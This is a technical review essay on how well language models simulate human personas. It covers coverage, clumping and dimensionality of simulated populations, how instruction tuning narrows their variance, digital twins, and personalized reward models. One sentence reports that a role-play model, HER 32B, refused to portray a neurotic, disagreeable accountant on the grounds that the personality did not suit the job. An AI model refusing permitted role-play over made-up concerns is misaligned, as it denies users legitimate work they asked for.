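Coverage = (1/N) × Σⱼ 1[d(hⱼ, G) ≤ rₖ(hⱼ)]

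Here N is the number of people, d(hⱼ, G) is the distance from person j to the nearest persona, rₖ(hⱼ) is the radius of the sphere, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The Hopkins statistic tests for clumping:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Each u is the distance from a random location to the nearest persona, and each w is the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbour. If the personas are spread irregularly but not clustered, the two distances are similar and H is about 0.5. If the personas are clustered, they are close to one another and far from most random locations, so H approaches 1.

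Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the points spread in around a given point. If the radius of a neighbourhood doubles, the number of neighbours doubles on a line, quadruples on a surface and grows by a factor of 2ᴰ in D dimensions. The estimate reads D from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

D = −1 / [(1/(k − 1)) × Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)], summing over i from 1 to k − 1

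The last two columns of the table, fidelity and gap, concern how the models treated the trait labels.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | Local dimensions | Fidelity | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
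| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models have between 4.6 and 7.3 local dimensions, at most about half the human figure. MiniMax-M2-Her has 22.3, but its coverage is 0.06, so its simulated people lie almost entirely outside the human range.

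The human figure of 14.4 is not a count of personality traits, because every answer also includes random error and something specific to the item, and both add variation in all 44 dimensions. A model can therefore score higher just by answering more erratically, as MiniMax-M2-Her may be doing. When it wrote three self-introductions for each persona, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as hedging and vocabulary.

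When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models gained little coverage or dimensionality and became more clumped.

### The effect of "high" and "low"

The trait labels could have caused much of this clumping. Five traits with three levels each allow 243 combinations, so if a model's answers depended only on the labels, the 1,144 personas would occupy at most 243 points, however well the model acted. Real people differ by degrees, and the 2,058 Americans had no such labels. Giving the models numerical trait scores from real people would show how much clumping remains without the labels.

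The labels also invite extremes, since a model told only that someone is "high" in extraversion has to guess how high. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned levels and the questionnaire scores. They measured exaggeration with Cohen's d:

d = (mean score of "high" personas − mean score of "low" personas) / standard deviation within the groups

All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d of at least 7.7. The paper compares this with human research, where a d of 2 counts as huge. That standard is too strict, because such research usually compares groups defined by something other than the trait, such as sex, rather than people picked from the trait's opposite ends.

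A fairer baseline is a trait that follows a bell curve, with the labels marking the bottom, middle and top thirds. Fidelity would then be 0.94, and the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4.1. Qwen3 32B has the same fidelity but a d of 13.7, so it still exaggerates badly by this standard. Qwen3 4B and CoSER-Llama 8B, at 4.2 and 4.1, do not. A population could therefore follow its labels as closely as Qwen3 32B does and still vary like a human one.

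Much of the exaggeration comes from low variation within each group. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the two group means can differ by at most 4, and a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation within the groups of less than 0.3. Two simulated "high" extraverts with different jobs, ages and hobbies give nearly the same answers.

Training models for role-play made the simulated populations less varied. Further training on characters from literature turned Llama 3.1 8B into CoSER-Llama 8B and lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. CoSER-Llama 8B answered "3" to 83.7% of the questions. Similar training lowered Qwen3 32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and coverage was lower still, at 0.38, for HER 32B, a related model trained with reinforcement learning. HER 32B also refused to play one neurotic, disagreeable accountant, partly on the grounds that the personality was unsuited to a stable accounting career.

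### A reversal on moral questions

The same personas also judged 131 moral dilemmas, and some models' results reversed. CoSER-Llama 8B, the most clumped on personality, had the highest dimensionality on the dilemmas, at 45.3. Qwen3 4B, which had the best coverage on personality, had the lowest, at 15.1. All 1,144 Qwen3 4B personas gave the same answer on 17 dilemmas.

A single diversity score for a model would therefore be misleading. The study has no human answers to the dilemmas, so it is hard to say which model did better on them. The persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's judgments. If the other attributes mattered as little, CoSER-Llama's variety could be mostly noise. Asking each persona the same dilemmas twice would test this, but Xiao and colleagues repeated only the self-introductions.

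### Do more detailed personas become more alike?

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) looked at activations instead of questionnaire answers. They began with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each model answered 72 questions about advertising, values and daily life as each persona. The researchers averaged the final-layer activations into one vector per persona and calculated the mean distance between these vectors.

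| Model | Age and gender | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 5.41 as the end point for the tuned Qwen 72B. It attributes that number to a fifth level of detail, but the table it cites has four levels and ends at 5.90.)

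Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this "persona manifold collapse", but distances can shrink without the number of dimensions falling. Measures of dimensionality such as effective rank stay the same when all distances shrink by the same factor. Adding attributes could increase the number of dimensions while reducing the distance along each.

Suppose a persona's vector is the average of independent, equally strong contributions from its m attributes. The typical distance between personas is then proportional to 1/√m. Going from two attributes to five would reduce it by 37%, even though the personas would differ in five ways instead of two. This averaging is enough to explain the fall in all three base models, but not the 54–59% fall in the tuned models.

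The researchers tested whether long prompts were the cause. They described the same attributes in prompts of 12 to about 2,050 tokens, and the distances did not steadily decline. This rules out length alone but not dilution, because the extra text still described the attributes that set the personas apart. A better control would add the same irrelevant paragraph to every persona.

They also tested behaviour, using surveys of political opinion, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites. They picked pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly and checked whether each model's versions of those groups disagreed by similar amounts. The correlations ranged from 0.30 for the base version of Qwen3 8B on political opinion to −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites. Choosing only pairs with strong disagreement narrows the range of the human data, which weakens any correlation, so these figures probably understate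 how well the models match people. Still, a model that captured which groups disagree most should not have produced so many negative correlations.

In a marketing test, simulated audiences predicted whether emails and social media posts would get high or low engagement. Audiences defined only by age and gender were right 70% of the time for emails, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles. For posts, audiences defined by age and gender averaged 62%, compared with 51–53% for the two kinds of profile.

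This is weak evidence about diversity, because the researchers averaged each audience's predictions, and an audience of nearly identical simulated people could still get the average right. The profiles also described each brand's ideal customers, who may not be typical of the people who see its posts. When the researchers rewrote one set of personas at different lengths, accuracy on posts ranged from 54% to 64%, a difference about as large as the advantage of the simpler personas.

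### Stronger models and matched people

Neither study directly counts dimensions in a leading proprietary model. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) comes closer, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. It built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. Each prompt gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers to 21 items based on Schwartz's values. The model then answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion, each in a separate conversation.

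The design avoids most of the problems with the persona labels, because the simulated people have the same backgrounds as the real people and the values come in six graded levels. Among the 12,442 people with complete data, the participation ratio of the answers was 9.67 for humans, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

Random error inflates the human participation ratio because it weakens the correlations between questions. Suchecki and Florès corrected some of their other results for this, but not the participation ratio. If 70% of the variance in people's answers is reliable and the errors are independent, the corrected human ratio is about 7.1. The same correction, with the reliability of 0.825 that they measured for GPT-5-mini, lowers the model's ratio to about 4.1, leaving a gap of three dimensions. If only half the variance in human answers were reliable, the human ratio would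 be about 4.7 and the gap would almost disappear. Asking the same people the same questions twice would help estimate how reliable their answers are, and therefore how large the gap is.

The simulated people gave a range of answers, not just middling ones. Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance on average, and they varied more than real people's answers on six questions. GPT-5-mini's answers had only 62% of the human variance, but they varied along slightly more dimensions than Gemini's.

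The models seem to lose dimensions by relying on whichever value sounds closest to the question. Caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the persona could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers on feeling responsible for climate change, compared with 25% for real people, whose country was a better predictor. If a few values strongly influence the answers to many questions, those answers will be correlated.

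Some kinds of people are almost absent among the simulated respondents. About 20% of the real respondents were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones.

Newer models are not clearly better. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real Americans on political surveys. Real people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, are only weakly correlated. In the open models Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B, those correlations were 1.6 to 3.2 times as strong, depending on the survey. In OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol they were 4.6 times as strong, and party identification explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it does in people. But the open models answered each question separately, while GPT-6.1-Sol answered them all in one go, so seeing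 its earlier answers may have made it more consistent.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, used a measure that avoids a weakness of coverage. Coverage only counts whether a persona falls inside a sphere, so a score near zero doesn't reveal how far outside the human range a population is. Their respondent coverage gap keeps the distances:

Gap = (95th percentile of distances from people to the nearest simulated person) / (95th percentile of distances from people to the nearest other person)

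A new sample of real people should score about 1. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on 100 questions from two American surveys, so the people they represented worst were 20–37% farther from a simulated person than from a real one. Kumagae and Kaneko also made random respondents by drawing each answer independently from the human percentages for that question, and these scored 1.16 and 1.25. The random respondents' answers vary along about as many dimensions as the questions allow, but the respondents are still unlike real people, so having many dimensions is not enough to make simulated people realistic.

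Larger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes matched or beat the random respondents. None beat a simple statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions, which scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the researchers fitted both alternatives to the same people they used for testing.

The best counter-evidence comes from tests of the Big Five. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models varying amounts of information about real people and had them answer Big Five questionnaires. On one questionnaire, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five groups of items regardless of how much it was told about the people. Other models did so in some conditions. But more than half the items reflected their trait more or less strongly than they do in people's answers,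 often more strongly. A simulated population can therefore keep all five traits but lose the finer differences within each.

### What instruction tuning changes

Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant causes the loss of variety. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' table, tuned models separate simple personas much more widely than base models do, but both separate personas with all five attributes about equally. Because distances fell further in tuned models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the collapse worse. The table suggests instead that tuning sharpened the contrast between simple personas, such as a young man and an old woman, without adding much to the contrast between more detailed ones.

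*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides more direct evidence from answers to the World Values Survey in twelve countries. Within each country, answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the standard deviation of human answers. After the first stage of Tulu 3, a public recipe for turning that model into an assistant, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Later stages barely changed the ratio. It was 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini.

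Models can produce variety by making mistakes, so the base model's extra spread isn't necessarily realistic. That model chose the person's actual answer 50.3% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the most common answer to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most human-like spread of the tuned models, at 0.87, but one of the lowest accuracies, at 43%.

Some loss of spread is also what anyone should expect from a model that gives its best guess. The variation in people's answers has two parts:

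total variance = variance between profiles' average answers + average variance within a profile

A perfect guesser would give each profile's average answer, which would remove all variation within profiles. In the European data, the persona predicted only 19% of the variance in people's answers, so a perfect guesser's answers would have √0.19, or about 0.44, times the human standard deviation. The tuned models' figures of around 0.6 are not far from that, although the surveys differ. Unlike a perfect guesser, though, the models of Suchecki and Florès overstate the differences between profiles. The variation that the persona could predict was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large in these models as in people, while most of the variation within profiles was missing.

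This also explains why rewarding accuracy reduces diversity. When Ziaei trained a Tulu model on survey answers, accuracy rose to 57.9%, but the spread of the model's answers fell to half the human level. For Nigeria, the spread fell to 11% of the human level.

Two other studies find similar effects of tuning, one outside persona work and one across many kinds of question. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers to a factual question fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups when they came from the base version of Qwen3 14B, and 3.6 when they came from the tuned version. *SimBench* (2025) found that tuned models predict people's answers better than base models when people mostly agree, but worse when people are divided, so the choice of model for a simulation depends on the question.

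### Attempts at repair

Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, does little to make simulated people more varied. In Ziaei's most accurate model, raising it from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Mixing in answers from an unaligned model increased the spread more, from 0.51 to 0.62.

Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories could all bring the correlations between issues closer to human levels, but mostly by making each persona inconsistent. When asked twice over ten days, real people switched sides on an issue 8% of the time, compared with 15–18% for Qwen personas with these remedies. Most of the improvement disappeared once the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently.

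Studies disagree about the effect of training on human answers. Ziaei found that it narrowed the spread, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents it as a solution, after training four models on three large opinion surveys. The second result concerns the range of answers that a demographic group gives to each question, so a model could match those ranges and still combine the answers into unrealistic people.

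Asking a model what percentage of a population would choose each option also can't show which opinions go together, because it produces no individuals. It does keep more variety than simulating people one by one. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), simulated individuals' answers were more concentrated on one option than the model's direct estimates in 85% of cases.

Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that building personas from people's earlier survey answers improved the match to the distribution of later answers, but did not recover how those answers were related across people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a 2025 study of personas built from extensive individual data, suggests a reason: the answers stay too close to what the model would say with no persona.

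The most promising fix gives each simulated person stable individual traits. Bang and colleagues assigned each one a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, and some issues on which they disagree with their party. Simulated people with less interest in politics disagree with their party more often, as research suggests real voters do. The researchers also adjusted the answers so that each party's overall percentages matched those of a separate half of the survey's real respondents.

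Each method's error is how far its correlations between questions were from the human ones. On one survey, two human samples differed by 1.10. With Qwen personas about as consistent as real people, the new method's error was 1.65 and the best alternative's was 2.15. The new method had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey. Results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. With totals for each party, a simple instruction to be diverse did better than the new method (1.91 against 2.22). GPT-6.1-Sol tended to apply each quirk to every question on a topic, which made the answers within that topic too consistent.

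The quirks are drawn at random, not from anyone's survey answers. They can make a simulated population more realistic, but they add no information about what any particular person thinks.

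## How finely can a model represent one person's values?

A few dimensions can distinguish many people. Five axes with ten distinguishable levels each give 100,000 possible profiles, so a model whose personas vary mainly along five directions could still place each person quite precisely. But even with more levels per axis, it could not represent differences between people that lie outside those directions.

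Ten levels is optimistic. By a standard measure from information theory, a scale with normally distributed scores distinguishes about

L = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

levels, where ρ is its reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that is not random error. A reliability of 0.9 gives 3.2 levels, so five independent scales distinguish about 320 profiles. Ten levels per scale would require a reliability of 0.99.

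A large number of possible profiles doesn't guarantee useful ones. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for relying on a few coarse dimensions of preference. They use 90 dimensions, each of which can be positive, negative or neutral for a given person, which allows 3⁹⁰ (about 9 × 10⁴²) profiles. Given two past interactions from a user, their model correctly predicted 54% of the time which of two responses the user would prefer. Rival methods reached 51% with 16 interactions, and guessing would get 50%.

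### Two people with the same Big Five scores

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical Big Five scores, but Ana thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food and Ben does not. Suppose also that differences between people have a total variance of 100, of which five shared axes account for 70 and 30 smaller, independent axes account for 1 each. One of the smaller axes is people's view of killing animals, and Ana is at +2 on it while Ben is at −2.

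The average squared distance between two random people is twice the total variance, or 200. A summary that keeps only the five shared axes preserves 140 of this, or 70%. It preserves none of the squared distance between Ana and Ben, which is 4², or 16. Someone relying on the summary would correctly predict that they are equally punctual and fond of parties, but would also expect them to order the same dinner, which they don't.

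The 70% is an average over all pairs of people and all the ways they differ. For a question that depends only on one of the small axes, the figure is zero. Dividing the five axes more finely would not help. A sixth axis would help only if it happened to be the right one, and in this example 30 candidates are tied. A questionnaire scored by facets or single items could separate Ana from Ben, but only if it included questions about animals.

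A language model can also tell them apart if Ana explains her view. Her explanation stays in the prompt while the model writes, whether or not any of the model's leading persona directions encode it. A model may therefore represent a person's values coarsely by default and still be able to use much finer detail from that person's own words.

### Default values and prompted values

Models express a narrow range of values by default. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on Schwartz's ten values, alongside those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 models examined more closely, 11 varied less than the least varied country.

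The models' lower variance doesn't show that they are unable to represent other values. A country's variance comes from different people, while a model's comes from the same model answering repeatedly. One person's answers would also vary less than a country's if that person took the survey many times.

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of three small models as they read statements that matched or didn't match 14 personas. Five were Big Five traits, five were ethical positions such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism, and four were political views. The personas differed substantially only in the last third of the layers. In the final layer of Llama 3 8B, the researchers searched the 4,096 numbers in each activation for those that responded most distinctively to each persona. The ethical positions overlapped most,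 sharing 17.6% of the numbers (about 720). The political views had the most numbers of their own, between 2.1% and 5.5% each (about 86 to 225).

Cintas and colleagues conclude that the model encodes political views more distinctly than ethical ones. If so, a model might confuse people with different moral theories more easily than people with different politics. But two representations can use the same coordinates and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. The shared coordinates may also encode the topic of a statement instead of a position on it. Among the political views, conservative and liberal statements overlapped most, probably because both are about politics.

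A model uses partly different mechanisms to express a value by default and to express it when instructed. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) extracted two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values, one from responses that expressed the value without instruction and one from responses to a prompt telling the model to hold it. The cosine similarity between a value's two vectors was consistently positive. The researchers then isolated the unique part of each vector by removing what it shared with the other, as in Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, and steered Qwen 2.5 7B with the two original vectors and the two unique parts. The table gives the average rise in the intended value's score across ten values and five languages.

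| Steering vector | Questionnaire (1–6) | Free-form answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unique to default | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Unique to prompted | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The prompted vectors had a clear advantage only on the questionnaire. Han and colleagues found that the part unique to prompted vectors mainly strengthens instruction following, which may matter more for choosing an option than for writing freely.

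Prompted vectors also made the model's writing less varied. When the researchers steered towards achievement, the frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work", "project" and "high" with the default one. A model told that someone values achievement may therefore portray a person who constantly talks about it.

Models have also learned which values tend to go together, but their answers reflect this only with suitable prompts. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, 300 times with each of five prompts. They compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. With only basic instructions, the correlations between values did not resemble the human ones. They matched best when the prompt told the model to answer as a person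 with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

The models filled in the other 18 values from that one, much as Schwartz's circle predicts. This produces realistic correlations across a population, but it is only a guess about any individual, based on what is typical. A law-abiding man who loves adventure would come out as less adventurous than he is, unless the prompt mentioned his love of adventure.

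### Describing a person in words

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much different descriptions of a person help a model predict that person's judgments. One model, the encoder, read some of the person's past ratings and wrote a "value profile", a description of the values that might explain them. Another model, the decoder, used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers also trained decoders that, instead of a profile, received the past ratings, the person's demographics, or nothing about the person. They tested all the decoders on people who were not in the training data.

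The information in a description is the amount by which it reduces the decoder's average error:

I(description) = H(rating | question) − H(rating | question, description)

Here H is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the decoder gave the person's actual rating. If a description raises that probability from 50% to 60% on every question, H falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the description contains 0.18 units of information.

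On the four largest data sets, past ratings were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics (which one data set lacked). The exception was a survey of American opinions, where demographics beat profiles because they included political affiliation. Profiles and demographics together generally did best, so each seems to contain information the other lacks.

Profiles preserved more than 70% of the information in the past ratings on all four data sets, but the ratings contain only part of what there is to know about a person's values. Suppose H is 1.00 with no description, 0.90 with past ratings and 0.93 with a profile. The profile preserves 70% of the information in the ratings (0.07 of the 0.10 reduction in H), but most of the uncertainty remains even with the ratings themselves.

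Sorensen and colleagues also tested how much they could simplify the profiles by sorting people into groups that shared one. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information in ratings of toxic language and 51% in the opinion survey. Eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. The main distinction in the toxicity ratings was between people who tolerate offensive language and people who don't, and in the opinion survey it was between liberals and conservatives.

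Groups preserved much less information about hate speech and moral judgments. The researchers suggest that disagreement on these subjects may be harder to categorise. The moral data are poor evidence of this because the researchers treated each of 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate "rater", which built variety into the data. The hate speech data, from 864 people, are better evidence that some disagreements need a finer description.

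The decoder's predictions did depend on the content of the profiles. For a question such as whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the researchers picked the two profiles that led to the most different predictions. Another model then correctly matched each profile to its prediction 80–96% of the time, depending on the data set.

The bigger risk is that the profile is wrong. Several different values can explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may choose between them arbitrarily. If Ana had only rated some recipes, the encoder might attribute her dislike of the meat dishes to concern about health, religion or climate change. All three explanations would fit her ratings, but they would lead to different predictions about leather shoes.

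### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that uses extensive information about a real person to answer new questions on that person's behalf. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, demographics, economic preferences and other topics. It then compared the twins with the same people on 164 new outcomes from 19 studies.

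| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the response scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged, so it measures whether people who score higher also have twins who score higher. A correlation of 0.197 means about 4% shared variance. The highest correlation reached with other settings or newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.232.

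Twins did better than average on some questions. On a question about lacking control, using the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins can therefore rank people roughly correctly while still missing their actual answers by almost as much as before.

A summary about a tenth as long worked nearly as well as the full set of answers. For example, it replaced the 44 answers to a Big Five questionnaire with trait scores and percentile ranks. The model therefore seems to have gained little from individual answers beyond what the summary preserved. This could be because the model is limited to a few axes, or because the individual answers had little bearing on the new questions.

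Other twins have much higher scores, but on different measures. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents given interviews and surveys matched people's survey answers 86% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers, compared with 74% for agents given only demographics. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in Park's study are across questions within each person. If almost everyone approves of honesty and disapproves of theft, a twin that gave everybody the average answer would do well on that measure without capturing any differences between individuals.

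Wang and colleagues used a stricter test on 12 behavioural experiments, in which different groups of people saw different versions of a question. They subtracted each group's average before correlating twins with people, so the correlation measured only how well the twins predicted who was above or below their group's average. The median correlation was 0.028. In a framing experiment, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, close to the human effect of 0.76, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003.

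Many of these experiments have no obvious connection to personality or demographics, so the researchers added one where party membership is directly relevant, a study of how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.222, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.017.

Correlations could be low even if the models represented people in fine detail, because answers to a single question about framing depend partly on chance, and even someone who knew a person very well might predict them badly. A regression trained on the same 500 answers would be a useful comparison. If it reached a correlation of 0.4 where the twins reach 0.2, that would show that the twins don't use some of the information in those answers.

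*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts a model's activations instead of its prompt. The researchers fitted the adjustments using a person's answers to 120 Big Five items, then predicted that person's answers to a 300-item version of the questionnaire. With this method, Llama 3 8B outperformed GPT-4o. But the new items measure the same five traits, so the test can't show whether the method captures anything outside them. The researchers also sorted more than 300,000 respondents into 300 clusters and tested only the person closest to the centre of each, so the sample favours people who are typical of their cluster.

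### Describing users by a few learned features

Reward models give more direct evidence of how many axes it takes to describe someone's preferences. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Most reward models give a response the same score for everyone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead calculate a separate score for each user i:

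rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y)

P(user i prefers y to y′) = σ[rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′)]

Here x is the user's request, y and y′ are two responses, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The J features φ are the same for everyone, and the model learns them from many users' choices. For a new user, it only has to learn the J weights λ.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with 40 answers per user, features beyond the sixth brought diminishing returns. Barreto and colleagues found that models with 32 or more features lost little accuracy as users' preferences became more varied, while models with fewer features lost more.

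Neither number is a good estimate for real people. Most of the preferences in the first experiment came from language models simulating users, and simulated people often vary less than real ones. The second experiment also used artificial users, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, in any combination. Thirteen numbers would describe any of these users exactly, but the model did best with at least 32, presumably because its learned features didn't exactly match those 13 properties.

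The best number of features also depends on how much the model has seen of each user. In a simple linear version with independent features of equal variance, leaving out a feature with weight λ adds λ² to the squared error. Estimating the weight from n answers adds about s²/n, where s² is the noise in one answer. Including the feature therefore pays only if

n > s² / λ²

A feature with half the weight needs four times as many answers, so the limit of six features comes partly from having only 40 answers per user. With more answers, smaller differences between people might become worth modelling.

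Learned weights helped real users. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to choose between two responses 15 times, then used their choices to personalise GPT-4o's answers. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of this preference could come from changes that most people would like, because the volunteers compared personalised answers only with default ones. Comparing them with answers personalised for somebody else would have shown how much.

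Two related systems, *FaST* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025), also represent each user's preferences using shared components. *LoRe* predicted new users' preferences better than the methods its developers compared it with.

The features have to come from disagreements between people. Barreto and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's choices without recording who had made them, and fitting individual weights to its features worked no better than ignoring individual differences altogether. A model's leading persona directions could have the same problem, because they reflect differences between the roles it plays, which may not match the differences between its users. In a small test reported in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) gave each user a weighted mix of four steering directions related to toxic language. The best version moved Llama 3.1 8B towards the user's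 preferred response in about 60% of 197 cases, but its lead over the other versions was within sampling error.

### Stereotypes and useful guesses

The case against relying on a few axes is that they push unusual people towards the typical pattern. This happens even when the axes are good, because a model with little evidence about someone should lean on what it knows about everyone else:

estimate = w × (the person's own evidence) + (1 − w) × (the typical person)

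w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of answers from the person, and k is the noise in one answer divided by the variance between people. If n and k are both 10, w is 0.5. The model then places someone who is three standard deviations from the average at about 1.5. This rule minimises the average error, but most of the remaining error is in the estimates for unusual people.

More answers reduce the pull, since w approaches 1 as n grows, but they don't make up for a missing axis. If no feature reflects Ana's view of killing animals, the model will still predict the wrong dinner after a thousand answers.

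Twins show some signs of this pull. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested. Twins were also less accurate for people with strong political views than for moderates, and for people with less education or income. On average, a twin given a person's full answers was closer to a twin given only the person's demographics (a distance of 0.132) than to the person (0.252). The researchers take this distance result as evidence of stereotyping, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two twins come from the same model and share its tendencies, while the person's answers include random error that no twin could reproduce.

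The argument for shared axes is that they let a model generalise from very little data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that five answers were enough for their model to beat a standard reward model on new users. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found something similar inside Gemma 3 27B, where one direction predicted the model's preferences across personas. After the researchers removed that direction, other, smaller directions held enough detail to predict preferences almost as well on familiar topics, but their predictions were much worse on new topics.

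On this view, the person's own words supply whatever the axes leave out. Sorensen and colleagues' results support this, since raw examples gave the decoder more information than profiles did. But when Barreto and colleagues put ten of a user's choices in the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both models predicted the user's other choices no better than chance. Their own model was right about 70% of the time with the same ten examples.

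That test put the chat models at a disadvantage, because the artificial users combined their preferences arbitrarily and only the specialised model had trained on others like them. Real people's preferences follow more familiar patterns, which a chat model can use to infer preferences it hasn't been told. Context may therefore work least well for people with unusual combinations of values, who need it most, because they are more like the artificial users.

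People's own instructions can also be less useful than their choices. In an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues with partly simulated users, responses that followed instructions written by the original participants beat generic responses 61.9% of the time, while responses based on five choices beat them 76.7% of the time. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that model judges agree less with human ratings when people disagree with one another, which is when personalisation matters most.

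The two arguments describe the same process with different outcomes. If Ana tells a model that killing animals for food is wrong, the model can infer that she may not want leather shoes, and she doesn't have to list every product she avoids. It may also infer that she is left-wing, because vegetarians are more often left-wing. If she is conservative, this stereotype is wrong and could affect answers that have nothing to do with food.

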